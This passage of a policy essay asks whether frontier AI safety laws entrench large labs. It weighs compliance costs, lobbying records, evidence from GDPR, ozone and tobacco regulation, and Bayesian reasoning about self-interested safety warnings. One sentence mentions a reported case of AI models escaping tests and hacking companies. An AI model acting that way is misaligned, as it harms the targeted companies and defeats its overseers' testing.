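Costs also jump at the threshold, where one more dollar of revenue can bring a $2 million bill. A company that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit would need another $10 million in sales, or 2% growth, to recover that. If compliance cost $50 million, it would have to grow by half. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that an unusual number of French firms stopped growing just short of 50 employees, where many extra duties under employment law began. An AI company whose revenue is doubling every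 year would be much less likely to stop at $499 million.

Public estimates of the cost of complying with the frontier AI laws are hard to find, and most of the figures in circulation measure something else. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates that AI regulation could cost billions of dollars across the economy, based partly on California's privacy rules. According to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), compliance cost PerceptIn, a startup that has since closed, more than $344,000 per deployment project, over twice what it spent on research and development. That figure comes from one company's account of deploying its products and does not measure the cost of complying with SB 53.

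The Massachusetts bill is specific enough to allow a rough calculation of compliance costs. A large developer would need at least three outside evaluations a year, an audit, two risk reports and, by default, quarterly summaries for the attorney general of the risks from models it uses internally. If, for illustration, each evaluation cost $1 million and everything else cost $1 million in total, the developer would pay $4 million, or 0.8% of revenue at the bill's threshold for large developers. Real prices could be higher because good evaluators are scarce. The bill would have the attorney general explore public or pooled funding for evaluators, which could shift some of the cost away from developers.

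The fines are small. A large developer would pay at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its August rate, Anthropic earned $3 million in about 24 minutes, while a company just over the threshold would need more than two days to earn that much. Fines this small support the view that the rules will be weak more than the view that they will be crushing, since a very rich company could treat them as a routine expense.

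### What the exemption leaves in place

Some duties apply regardless of a developer's revenue. The law firm ZwillGen explains that SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a basic transparency report when it releases or substantially modifies a frontier model. The Massachusetts text also requires all frontier developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A university that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to comply, though few universities could afford to train one.

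The exemption also doesn't protect startups from burdens that large companies pass on to their customers. A lab that has to manage catastrophic risk may ask a startup to verify its users, keep records or avoid certain kinds of work, and may raise its prices to pay for audits. SB 1047 would have burdened customers more directly, by making computing providers check the identity of anyone who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Startups can avoid some of a lab's terms by using open-weight models, which is one reason the right to release such models matters to companies that will never train a frontier model.

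Most of the rules that startups complain about are employment and consumer protection laws, not frontier safety laws. According to the Fortune article, American states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed at least 145. The article's example is a hiring tool that must comply with California's rules on record-keeping and anti-bias testing, Colorado's on impact assessments and New York City's on bias audits. These laws may well favour companies with large legal departments, but a critic who cites them against SB 53 is blaming advocates of catastrophic-risk rules for a different kind of law.

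The state laws are easier on well-funded newcomers than Anthropic's June framework would be. They count revenue but not research spending, so a lab like Safe Superintelligence could raise billions and still avoid the main duties until it had customers. A lab owned by a large company would not escape this way under the Massachusetts text, which adds up the revenue of all companies under common control.

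Whether small companies stay exempt depends on whether the thresholds keep up with the technology. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually catch smaller firms that may be unable to comply, because computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. He would regulate the leading companies themselves, including how they do research and use models internally, instead of particular models. The $500 million test goes part of the way towards this. In Massachusetts, the attorney general would have to review the definitions every year and consider the views of open-source developers, but only the legislature could change them.

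Ball acknowledges that his approach does not solve the problem of controlling open weights. A large open-weight developer might therefore meet every deadline and pay for every audit, but still be unable to offer the safeguards a regulator wanted. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risk, but expected this could change.

### Who lobbied for what

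If strict safety rules favoured the largest companies, one would expect those companies to lobby for them. Mostly they have done the opposite.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. In August 2024 OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set such rules instead. Anthropic offered to support the bill only if legislators amended it, objecting to letting the state sue before any harm had occurred and to creating a new regulatory agency. After Wiener accepted many of its changes, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill.

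Large companies opposed SB 1047, but it could still have harmed small ones. A company may oppose a rule that would help it against startups if the same rule exposes it to expensive lawsuits. Anthropic's changes also weakened the bill, as Abeba Birhane and other critics of corporate influence would have predicted.

The California Legislature lists advocacy groups, not AI companies, as the sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz was hostile to this kind of law. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published on the firm's site, argued that bills in California and New York threatened to impose costs far outside those states, and that these costs outweighed the local benefits. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had accepted the European code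 of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Legislators added mandatory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the bill passed.

New York's law followed a similar course. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to the bill partly to pressure from the technology industry.

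Earlier versions of the New York bill included outside evaluations, whistleblower protection, and a tier for cheap distilled models that could have applied to a small developer. All three were removed. The pressure on New York's legislators therefore produced a law that required less of the large labs and almost nothing of anyone else. This is close to the weak regulation that critics like Noah expect, and it is hard to reconcile with a plot to burden startups with paperwork.

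In Illinois, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which will require outside audits from 2028, after opposing similar earlier efforts, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* by Engine, which lobbies for startups. OpenAI called the approach "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. It also backed SB 3444, a bill to limit frontier developers' liability for catastrophes, while Anthropic supported a competing bill, Munis (2026) reported. A liability shield reserved for frontier developers would favour large companies much more plainly than an audit requirement would, because a smaller developer sued over a similar harm could not use it.

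OpenAI and Anthropic differed most clearly over a Massachusetts bill. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a version without the independent testing, public findings and civil penalties in the version Anthropic had endorsed weeks earlier. On 23 July Senator Rush offered an amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), that added risk reports, audits and evaluations. The Senate passed the stronger text the next day, and Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". By September Google also opposed the evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

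OpenAI objected partly on safety grounds, warning that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared Illinois's audits to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. He has a point about the workload. But the evaluations happen on a regular schedule, and nothing in the bill makes a developer wait for one before releasing a model. The state also could not use the findings to stop AI development, so any delay would have to come from the work itself or from a company's own caution.

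Terms.Law (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a ratchet, in which each state asks for a little more than the one before. This could be an attempt to raise rivals' costs, but those costs would fall on OpenAI, Google and others of similar size, while a ten-person startup is exempt. Anthropic has also been inconsistent, since its leaked October draft would have overridden several state laws the company had supported.

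The bill may still fail. The House version contains no AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). They had not agreed by early December, and the bill expires if they do not finish by 5 January.

Most campaign money has gone to opposing state safety laws. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Leading the Future, a new network of political groups, was starting with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Joe Lonsdale, who later complained about people who fund campaigns for stricter rules, also backed it. The network wants one light national standard. When Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran for Congress, the network chose him as its first target. Meta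 set up political groups of its own.

Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Companies on both sides were therefore trying to buy influence over the rules. But the opponents of state regulation had the larger initial fund, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped to pay for it. His spending does not fit the claim that the biggest AI companies are jointly buying strict laws to keep out competitors.

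### Who controls the regulator?

On 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export-control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Axios, the dispute began when the White House identified a security vulnerability and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. The controls forced both models offline for nearly three weeks. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in February, after a quarrel over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

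It is hard to argue that Anthropic controlled the officials who did this. At the annual rate it had reached by August, three weeks of its total revenue would come to about $3.7 billion. The two models earned only part of that, but the lost sales could easily have exceeded many years of audit costs, a loss no company would plausibly accept as part of a plan to manage its regulator.

The episode is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. Stigler's theory was about what industries get from government, and a government can serve an industry while punishing one of its members. OpenAI and Google may have gained customers while Anthropic's models were offline. But Axios traces the controls to the argument over the vulnerability and does not suggest that a competitor asked for them, so the White House seems to have been in charge.

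The government also used a power it already had. Congress had passed no AI licensing law, and the administration's scheme for testing models before release was voluntary. People who oppose a new regulator because officials might abuse its powers should therefore compare those powers with what officials can already do under export laws that weren't written for chatbots. A statute that listed the grounds for blocking a model and allowed a quick appeal might protect developers better than the present arrangement, but a vague one would give the same officials another power they could abuse.

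A startup with one product has more to fear from this sort of discretion than from SB 53. Open weights offer partial protection, because copies already on customers' machines would keep running while the developer argued with the government. Officials know this, which gives them a reason to intervene before release.

### Evidence from privacy law and medical devices

Opponents of AI regulation often point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* says that several studies associate the law with fewer new apps and more concentrated markets. This is broadly correct, and the studies are the best available evidence that a well-meant technology law can help large companies.

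In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for technology such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

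In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. They found that websites cut back on suppliers, including websites that the law did not bind. Google lost less than smaller suppliers and gained market share.

The largest estimates come from Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, whose *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. The researchers also modelled the market without the law and estimated that the law had reduced the benefit to consumers by about a third. This last estimate depends on their model and excludes any gains in privacy.

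These results apply better to Europe's AI Act than to SB 53, because the GDPR covers businesses of almost any size that handle Europeans' data, while SB 53 exempts small AI companies from its main duties. There are also millions of potential app makers, but only a few dozen organisations can train a model anywhere near the frontier, and the price of computing keeps most newcomers out regardless of the law. The halving of entry that Janssen and colleagues found could not happen on that scale in a market so few can enter, but it could happen among companies that build products on top of models if legislators extended the duties to them.

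Customers' behaviour under the GDPR should worry exempt AI companies. Websites dropped small suppliers, apparently in part because a famous one looked safer. A hospital might likewise prefer a model with a published independent evaluation to one from a startup that was exempt from evaluation. The startup could pay for an evaluation voluntarily, but it would then bear the fixed cost that the exemption was supposed to spare it.

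Medical devices provide a partial counterexample. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to the American market waited about seven months (34%) longer for approval than the first company to follow it. The approval process therefore favoured the follower over the pioneer, which is roughly what Amodei says tiered testing would do in AI. But Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which is consistent with the delay being harder for them to afford.

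The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Approval became much faster after regulators published objective guidelines for a type of device. If AI testing works in a similar way, a small developer approaching the frontier would benefit from knowing, before it pays to train a model, exactly which tests the model must pass.

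## Does a speaker's financial interest discredit a safety warning?

Even a rule that spares every small company can be pointless if the danger behind it is not real, and much of what the public knows about dangerous AI comes from companies that sell AI. When Sacks called Anthropic's warnings "fear-mongering", he was inviting people to discount them because Anthropic stood to profit. Such an argument from motive is sometimes a good one, depending mainly on whether the listener can check what the speaker says.

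### Arguments anyone can check and claims taken on trust

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel warned against it in their 1934 textbook, *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*. A common example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence for a chemical structure, but chemists know from experiments that benzene is a ring.

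Amodei argues that open-weight models should be tested before release because nobody can recall them afterwards. Anthropic might well gain if Congress agreed, but his financial interest has no bearing on whether the conclusion follows, and someone who distrusts him can check each step of the argument. Likewise, selling chips doesn't weaken Nvidia's argument that defenders need strong models of their own.

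Testimony is different because outsiders may have only the speaker's word for it, as they would if Anthropic reported that a model gave an amateur real help with a pathogen in an internal test. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He says the layperson may properly use evidence of the experts' interests and biases, along with their track records and the opinions of other experts. He adds that further experts lend little support if they merely repeat the first one. More than a thousand lab employees signed the July petition, but many of them may be relying on the same few internal results.

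The same statement can be an argument to one listener and testimony to another. A security researcher can follow a technical case that a senator has to take on trust. Motive also matters a little even when listeners can check every step, because an interested speaker chooses which arguments to make. A company's case may be sound and still leave out the best opposing point, which is a reason to look for that point before accepting the conclusion.

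### How far a warning should move a reader

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an interest should count. In this case it reads:

P(real | warning) = P(warning | real) × P(real) ÷ [P(warning | real) × P(real) + P(warning | not real) × P(not real)]

Suppose a reader thinks a hazard has a 30% chance of being real. A company would have a 90% chance of warning about it if it were real and, because the company profits from warnings, a 60% chance even if it were not. Out of 1,000 such hazards, the company would warn of 270 of the 300 that are real and 420 of the 700 that are not. Of those 690 warnings, 270 are true, so a warning should raise the reader's estimate from 30% to about 39%.

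If the company had only a 0.1 probability of warning about a hazard that isn't real, it would issue 70 false warnings instead of 420. Then 270 of its 340 warnings would be true, and the reader should put the probability that the hazard is real at about 79%. The hazard and the company's reliability when the hazard is real are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how readily the company raises a false alarm.

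A financial interest therefore weakens a warning as evidence and can justify ignoring it, but it cannot justify believing the opposite. If the company would warn with probability 0.9 whether or not the hazard is real, its warning is not evidence either way, and the reader's estimate stays at 30%. The estimate would fall below 30% only if the company were more likely to warn of an unreal hazard than a real one, and hardly anyone accuses Anthropic of that.

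The number is hard to choose. Most companies play down the dangers of their products because warnings drive customers away, and cigarette makers did so for decades. A warning from such a company would be strong evidence. A warning from an AI company can be weaker evidence, because calling its model dangerously capable also tells investors that the model is capable. So 0.1 is probably too low for a general warning about powerful AI. It may be about right for an embarrassing admission, such as Anthropic's report that its models had escaped tests and hacked companies.

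### Test results that outsiders cannot see

A company with private test results can mislead people without lying by publishing only the alarming ones. Suppose each test detects a real hazard 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is hazardous should raise that estimate to 79% on learning that the company ran one test and it raised an alarm. But if the company ran ten tests, each with its own independent chance of error, a harmless model has a 65% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Knowing only that at least one of the ten tests raised an alarm should therefore raise the reader's estimate to about 40%.

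Every published result in that example is accurate, but the reader is missing most of the evidence because they don't know how many tests were run. The same problem occurs in reverse when a company publishes its reassuring results and withholds the others, and a company about to release a product has an obvious reason to do that.

An independent test can restore much of the credibility a warning loses because of the speaker's financial interest. If a reader who thinks there is a 39% chance that the hazard is real learns that an outside assessor also found it, using a test with the same error rates, that estimate should rise to about 85%. This works only if the assessor's mistakes are unrelated to the company's. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers who pick their own safety auditors create a conflict of interest. An auditor who wants to be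 hired again will usually lean towards reassurance, so this conflict should make people more suspicious of a clean result than of an alarming one.

Some hazards are much easier to check than others. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the software's maker can confirm the flaw and repair it, so nobody has to rely on the lab's word. A lab that tested whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon cannot publish the transcripts without giving readers any help the model provided. The lab's financial motive is therefore a stronger reason to doubt its warnings about biology, and the remedy is to let a few trusted outsiders see the results in confidence.

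### The interests of people who oppose restraint

The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Suppose a chip maker would lose sales under restrictions, and so has a 60% chance of calling them unnecessary even if the hazard is real, compared with 90% if it is not. A reader who starts out 30% confident that the hazard is real should drop to about 22% after hearing the reassurance. If the reader also hears the warning from the company that would raise a false alarm 60% of the time, and the two speakers judged independently, the statements cancel and the reader returns to 30%.

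Much of the public quarrel between Anthropic and its opponents has limited value as evidence, since chip makers, venture capitalists and open-weight vendors have their own reasons to want light rules. Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz can't consistently ask people to discount Amodei's forecasts because he profits from them without accepting the same discount on their own. But their arguments that can be checked, such as that an American approval process would not have stopped Moonshot, deserve an answer whoever makes them.

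Statements against the speaker's interest are more credible because the speaker would be unlikely to make them if they were false. Z.AI sells open-weight models but still endorsed stricter triggers for testing them. Amodei admitted that keeping Chinese models out of American businesses would protect companies like his.

Academics have interests too, though usually smaller ones, so a reader who dismissed everyone with something to gain would have almost nobody left to listen to. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a blog post defending philosophers with ties to the AI industry, acknowledges that they have a conflict of interest but denies that it is significant. It points out that an article about AI is far more likely to be published if it criticises the technology, and that grants tend to go to people who can describe an ethical problem.

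### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are the best-known case of a company gaining from a safety rule that also worked. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, with about half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop making them if "credible research" showed a significant threat, and meanwhile lobbied to delay regulation.

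Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain how DuPont's interests then changed. The United States restricted CFCs in aerosols in the 1970s, which left American producers with too many factories and a product whose price barely moved in real terms for over a decade. DuPont knew of substitutes, but they cost more, and no customer would switch while CFCs were available. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont spent some $70 million researching substitutes in the late 1970s, then stopped the funding when scientific estimates of ozone damage fell in the early 1980s.

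British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The next year, two DuPont scientists ran the available models and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. In September 1986 the company called for an international agreement to limit emissions. Its statement openly said that neither the market nor regulation had provided "the needed incentives" to sell alternatives, and that with those incentives the alternatives could be on sale in about five years. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* later quoted a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

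DuPont thus had a reason to support limits whether or not CFCs were dangerous, so its support in 1986 was weak evidence that they were. Its earlier doubts had been weak evidence too. As late as 4 March 1988, its chairman wrote to senators that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a critical Greenpeace history, quotes the letter. Less than three weeks later, after an international panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

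Governments did not have to trust DuPont at either point. University chemists proposed the mechanism, British scientists found the ozone hole, and in 1987 researchers flying through the Antarctic stratosphere measured the chlorine compound that linked CFCs to the hole. Pressure for a rule also came from outside the company. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts how the environmental group sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and won a settlement that required the agency to decide on domestic limits. American producers then faced possible rules that would bind them but not their foreign rivals, which made a treaty more attractive.

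The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, including DuPont's own, but did not require anyone to buy DuPont's replacements, so buyers were free to find something better. Electronics manufacturers, who had been among the most profitable customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. Congress put a windfall tax on the remaining CFCs in 1990 and limited HCFCs, substitutes that also damage ozone, over DuPont's objections. Even so, Maxwell and Briscoe count large producers as winners and small ones, especially in developing countries, as the main losers.

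The result was good for nearly everyone else. The UN's weather agency, WMO, expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026), but NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, blamed the weather and said the long-term recovery was on track.

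Industry's needs did influence the treaty. It exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western et al., 2026) finds that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. A company that helped tighten one rule may also resist the next. In 2017 Chemours, which DuPont had spun off two years earlier, asked the EPA for help promoting its new coolants and holding off greener ones, according to The Intercept (2018).

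### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris sold about half of America's cigarettes when Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. The law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco products for the first time. Philip Morris had supported FDA regulation for most of the decade, as had the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the main cancer, heart and lung charities. Opponents nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". They included Philip Morris's largest rivals, Reynolds American and Lorillard, which said the bill would lock in Philip Morris's lead.

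The rivals had a case, since the law restricted advertising, which a new brand needs more than Marlboro does. Products already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market without review, but companies needed the FDA's permission to sell a genuinely new one or to claim that a product was less harmful than ordinary cigarettes. The agency could not ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, who studied the company's internal documents for a 2005 article in the journal *Tobacco Control*, concluded that Philip Morris wanted regulation to improve its public image and its position in lawsuits, which are also private gains, though different from market share.

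Other parts of the law are hard to explain as favours to Philip Morris. It banned words such as "light" and "low", which had helped sell Marlboro Lights to people worried about their health. It funded the FDA's work through fees based on market share, so Philip Morris owed far more than a small competitor. It also banned most flavours in cigarettes but left menthol to a later decision. That exemption spared Philip Morris's menthol brands, but Lorillard, which made the leading menthol cigarette, Newport, benefited even more and still opposed the bill.

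Government and university scientists had established decades earlier that smoking kills, so Philip Morris's motive was irrelevant to whether cigarettes needed regulating. But legislators should have given that motive a great deal of weight when they read the clauses about new products. Reviewing new products more strictly than cigarettes, the most dangerous product on the market, makes sense if the new products are likely to be worse, but much less sense if some of them are safer.

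The FDA extended the law to e-cigarettes in 2016. By the autumn of 2021 it had refused applications covering roughly a million flavoured products, many of them from small companies, while ordinary cigarettes stayed on sale. The first e-cigarette it authorised, in October 2021, belonged to Reynolds, which had fought the law. The burden of review evidently favoured large companies in general more than the one that had lobbied for it. Adult smoking fell from about 21% in 2009 to under 12% in 2022, but it had been falling for decades and cigarette taxes also rose, so it is uncertain how much the law contributed.

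The ozone treaty did better because it restricted the existing product, cutting production of the chemicals that were doing the damage. Governments then tightened it as measurements came in. The tobacco law left the existing product on the market and put its strictest test on replacements. An AI law that required review of every new model but exempted equally capable models already on sale would repeat that mistake, and the companies selling those models would have reason to support it.

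A speaker's motive also matters more with AI than in either of those cases, because some of the most important evidence about frontier models is inside the companies that build them. By contrast, outsiders had measured the ozone hole and counted the deaths from smoking.

### Does the risk of capture count against regulating AI?

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf focuses on regulation rather than speakers' motives. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI and Society*, 2025), he argues that AI safety regulation is especially prone to capture and that this is a reason to be wary of it. Dickinson cites him for three features of the industry that create the risk: fast-changing technology, companies that know far more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands.

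The premise is plausible. Dickinson adds that even an agency with good engineers would not know how companies adjust their systems in use or weigh one risk against another, so it would have to ask them. Like a reader who cannot see the test results, the agency will tend to hear about the dangers that support the rule the company prefers.

This is a reason for wariness, but showing that capture is likely isn't enough to reject regulation. The decision also depends on how much good a well-made rule would do and how much harm a captured one would do, compared with having no rule. Suppose a well-made rule would do $10 billion worth of good, and a captured version would do $2 billion worth of harm. The rule is worth adopting unless the chance of capture is above 83%. If the captured version would do $10 billion worth of harm, the limit drops to 50%. The Montreal Protocol enriched its largest corporate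 supporter and was still far better than no treaty.

Capture can also produce weak rules or none, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about this outcome. If they are right, a legislature that declined to act for fear of capture would give some of the companies what they had lobbied for. Relying on general law, as Dickinson prefers, does not avoid the problem either, because someone who sues an AI company also has to find out what the company knew.

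Metcalf's worry is strongest where a bad rule is worse than none, which can happen. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) presents a mathematical model of two companies, one that develops a general-purpose AI system and one that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a badly designed minimum standard can make the final product less safe, because when the law obliges the second company to invest in safety, the first may invest less and rely on the second to make up the difference. Better-designed rules improved safety and could leave both companies better off.

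This result comes from a model of incentives and isn't based on measurements of real companies. But it identifies a kind of rule that a large lab might be glad to support, one that places the duty on its customers. A legislator who shares Metcalf's concern could use the result to decide which of the labs' proposals to distrust most, without judging whether the people proposing them are sincere.

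## Does the accusation make developers less willing to hold back?

Legislators can judge a proposed rule without deciding whether the company behind it is sincere, but developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights usually face no law against it. The people urging them to hold back may work for a competitor, and developers who distrust those people may not listen. The accusation of capture could therefore weaken restraint even if every AI law spares small companies.

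The accusation could still be right even if it makes developers less willing to hold back. If a lab uses safety to protect its sales, it deserves most of the blame when people stop listening to it. But a dangerous model does the same harm no matter who is to blame for its release.

### How an accusation could lead to a release

An accusation of fear-mongering can change what a developer believes about the danger. A developer who took a lab's warning about biological weapons seriously, but later decides that the lab would have issued it even if there were no danger, has good reason to lower their estimate of the risk. They may then skip tests they would otherwise have run.

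A developer can also still believe the hazard is real but stop feeling bound by the norm. Konwinski is close to this position. He accepts that advanced systems could help people develop biological weapons but denies that a few companies should decide who works on those systems. A developer who agrees with him might still withhold a model after weighing the risk, but not because Anthropic asked.

Norms also depend on what colleagues will think. If most of them see the large labs as a cartel, they will see publishing a strong model as fair competition and may even applaud it. People at the labs sometimes encourage this view of them. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Dean Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. An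 open-weight developer could easily read that as a complaint about lost business.

The accusation can also divide people who agree about the danger. In 2023 LeCun told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to corporate lobbyists, which gave other scientists a reason to keep their distance from the labs. A researcher who wants careful testing of open models might refuse to work on a joint standard with Anthropic for fear of looking like its ally. The evidence is only anecdotal, and some of it suggests otherwise. Thinking Machines belongs to Nvidia's open-model alliance, yet the company's chief scientist signed the July petition.

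### Experiments on interest, legitimacy and hypocrisy

When a drug company pays for a trial, doctors have to decide how much to trust an interested party. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes a 2012 experiment in which Aaron Kesselheim and eight co-authors gave 269 American physicians three summaries each of invented trials of invented drugs. The researchers varied how rigorous the trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder. The physicians could tell good methods from bad, but at the same level of rigour they trusted the industry trials less. The odds that they would prescribe the drug were about half as high for an industry trial as for an NIH one.

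Later experiments did not find this effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, tested 354 French general practitioners with summaries drawn from 75 real industry-funded trials. Naming the funder raised confidence by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and naming the authors' financial ties as well lowered it by 0.4. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug. They rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when it did not.

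The same psychiatrists strongly agreed (8.0 out of 10 on average) that a drug company can influence a study's results, but they evidently did not apply this belief to the summary in front of them. Developers may likewise agree that Anthropic has an interest and still judge a technical report on its merits. But a line about funding at the bottom of a summary is much milder than a presidential adviser's public accusation of fear-mongering, so an accusation may have a larger effect than the funding line did in these experiments.

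The best-known evidence on legitimacy comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler, who interviewed a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents in the spring of 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, and what they thought of the police and courts. He found that people complied more when they thought the authorities were legitimate, and also when they thought the law was morally right. He published this result in 1990 and summarises it in *Obeying the Law in America*.

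Tyler relied on what people said about their own behaviour, and he studied authorities with jurisdiction. Anthropic has no jurisdiction over other developers, so those who never felt a duty to obey it can't lose that feeling. Tyler's finding about morality is more encouraging for safety advocates, because it suggests that developers who think some releases are wrong will tend to hold back, whatever they think of Amodei.

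Cause and effect may also run in the opposite direction. In an experiment with about 500 people, *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* found that participants who morally agreed with an act rated the legitimacy of the police department that punished it at 3.36 on average, compared with 4.50 among those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also less willing to obey the law in general. A developer who already thinks that publishing weights is a good deed may therefore distrust the labs for opposing it, and so find the accusation of capture convincing. If a survey found that distrustful developers published more, it would not show that the distrust came first. In the same experiment, participants who read that the police had followed fair procedures rated their legitimacy at 4.29 on average, compared with 3.57 when the procedures were unfair.

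Critics of the labs often accuse them of hypocrisy as well as self-interest. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand, 2017) reports five online studies of what people dislike about hypocrites. In the first, 619 participants thought better of a character who condemned an act such as cheating in an exam, but only if they did not know how the character behaved. In a later study, participants judged people who illegally downloaded music more harshly if they condemned the practice than if they falsely denied doing it.

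Jordan and her colleagues conclude that people resent hypocrites for gaining a good reputation they have not earned. Participants forgave hypocrites who admitted to the act they were condemning, and judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and condemned nobody, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. Confessing to an unrelated offence did not help.

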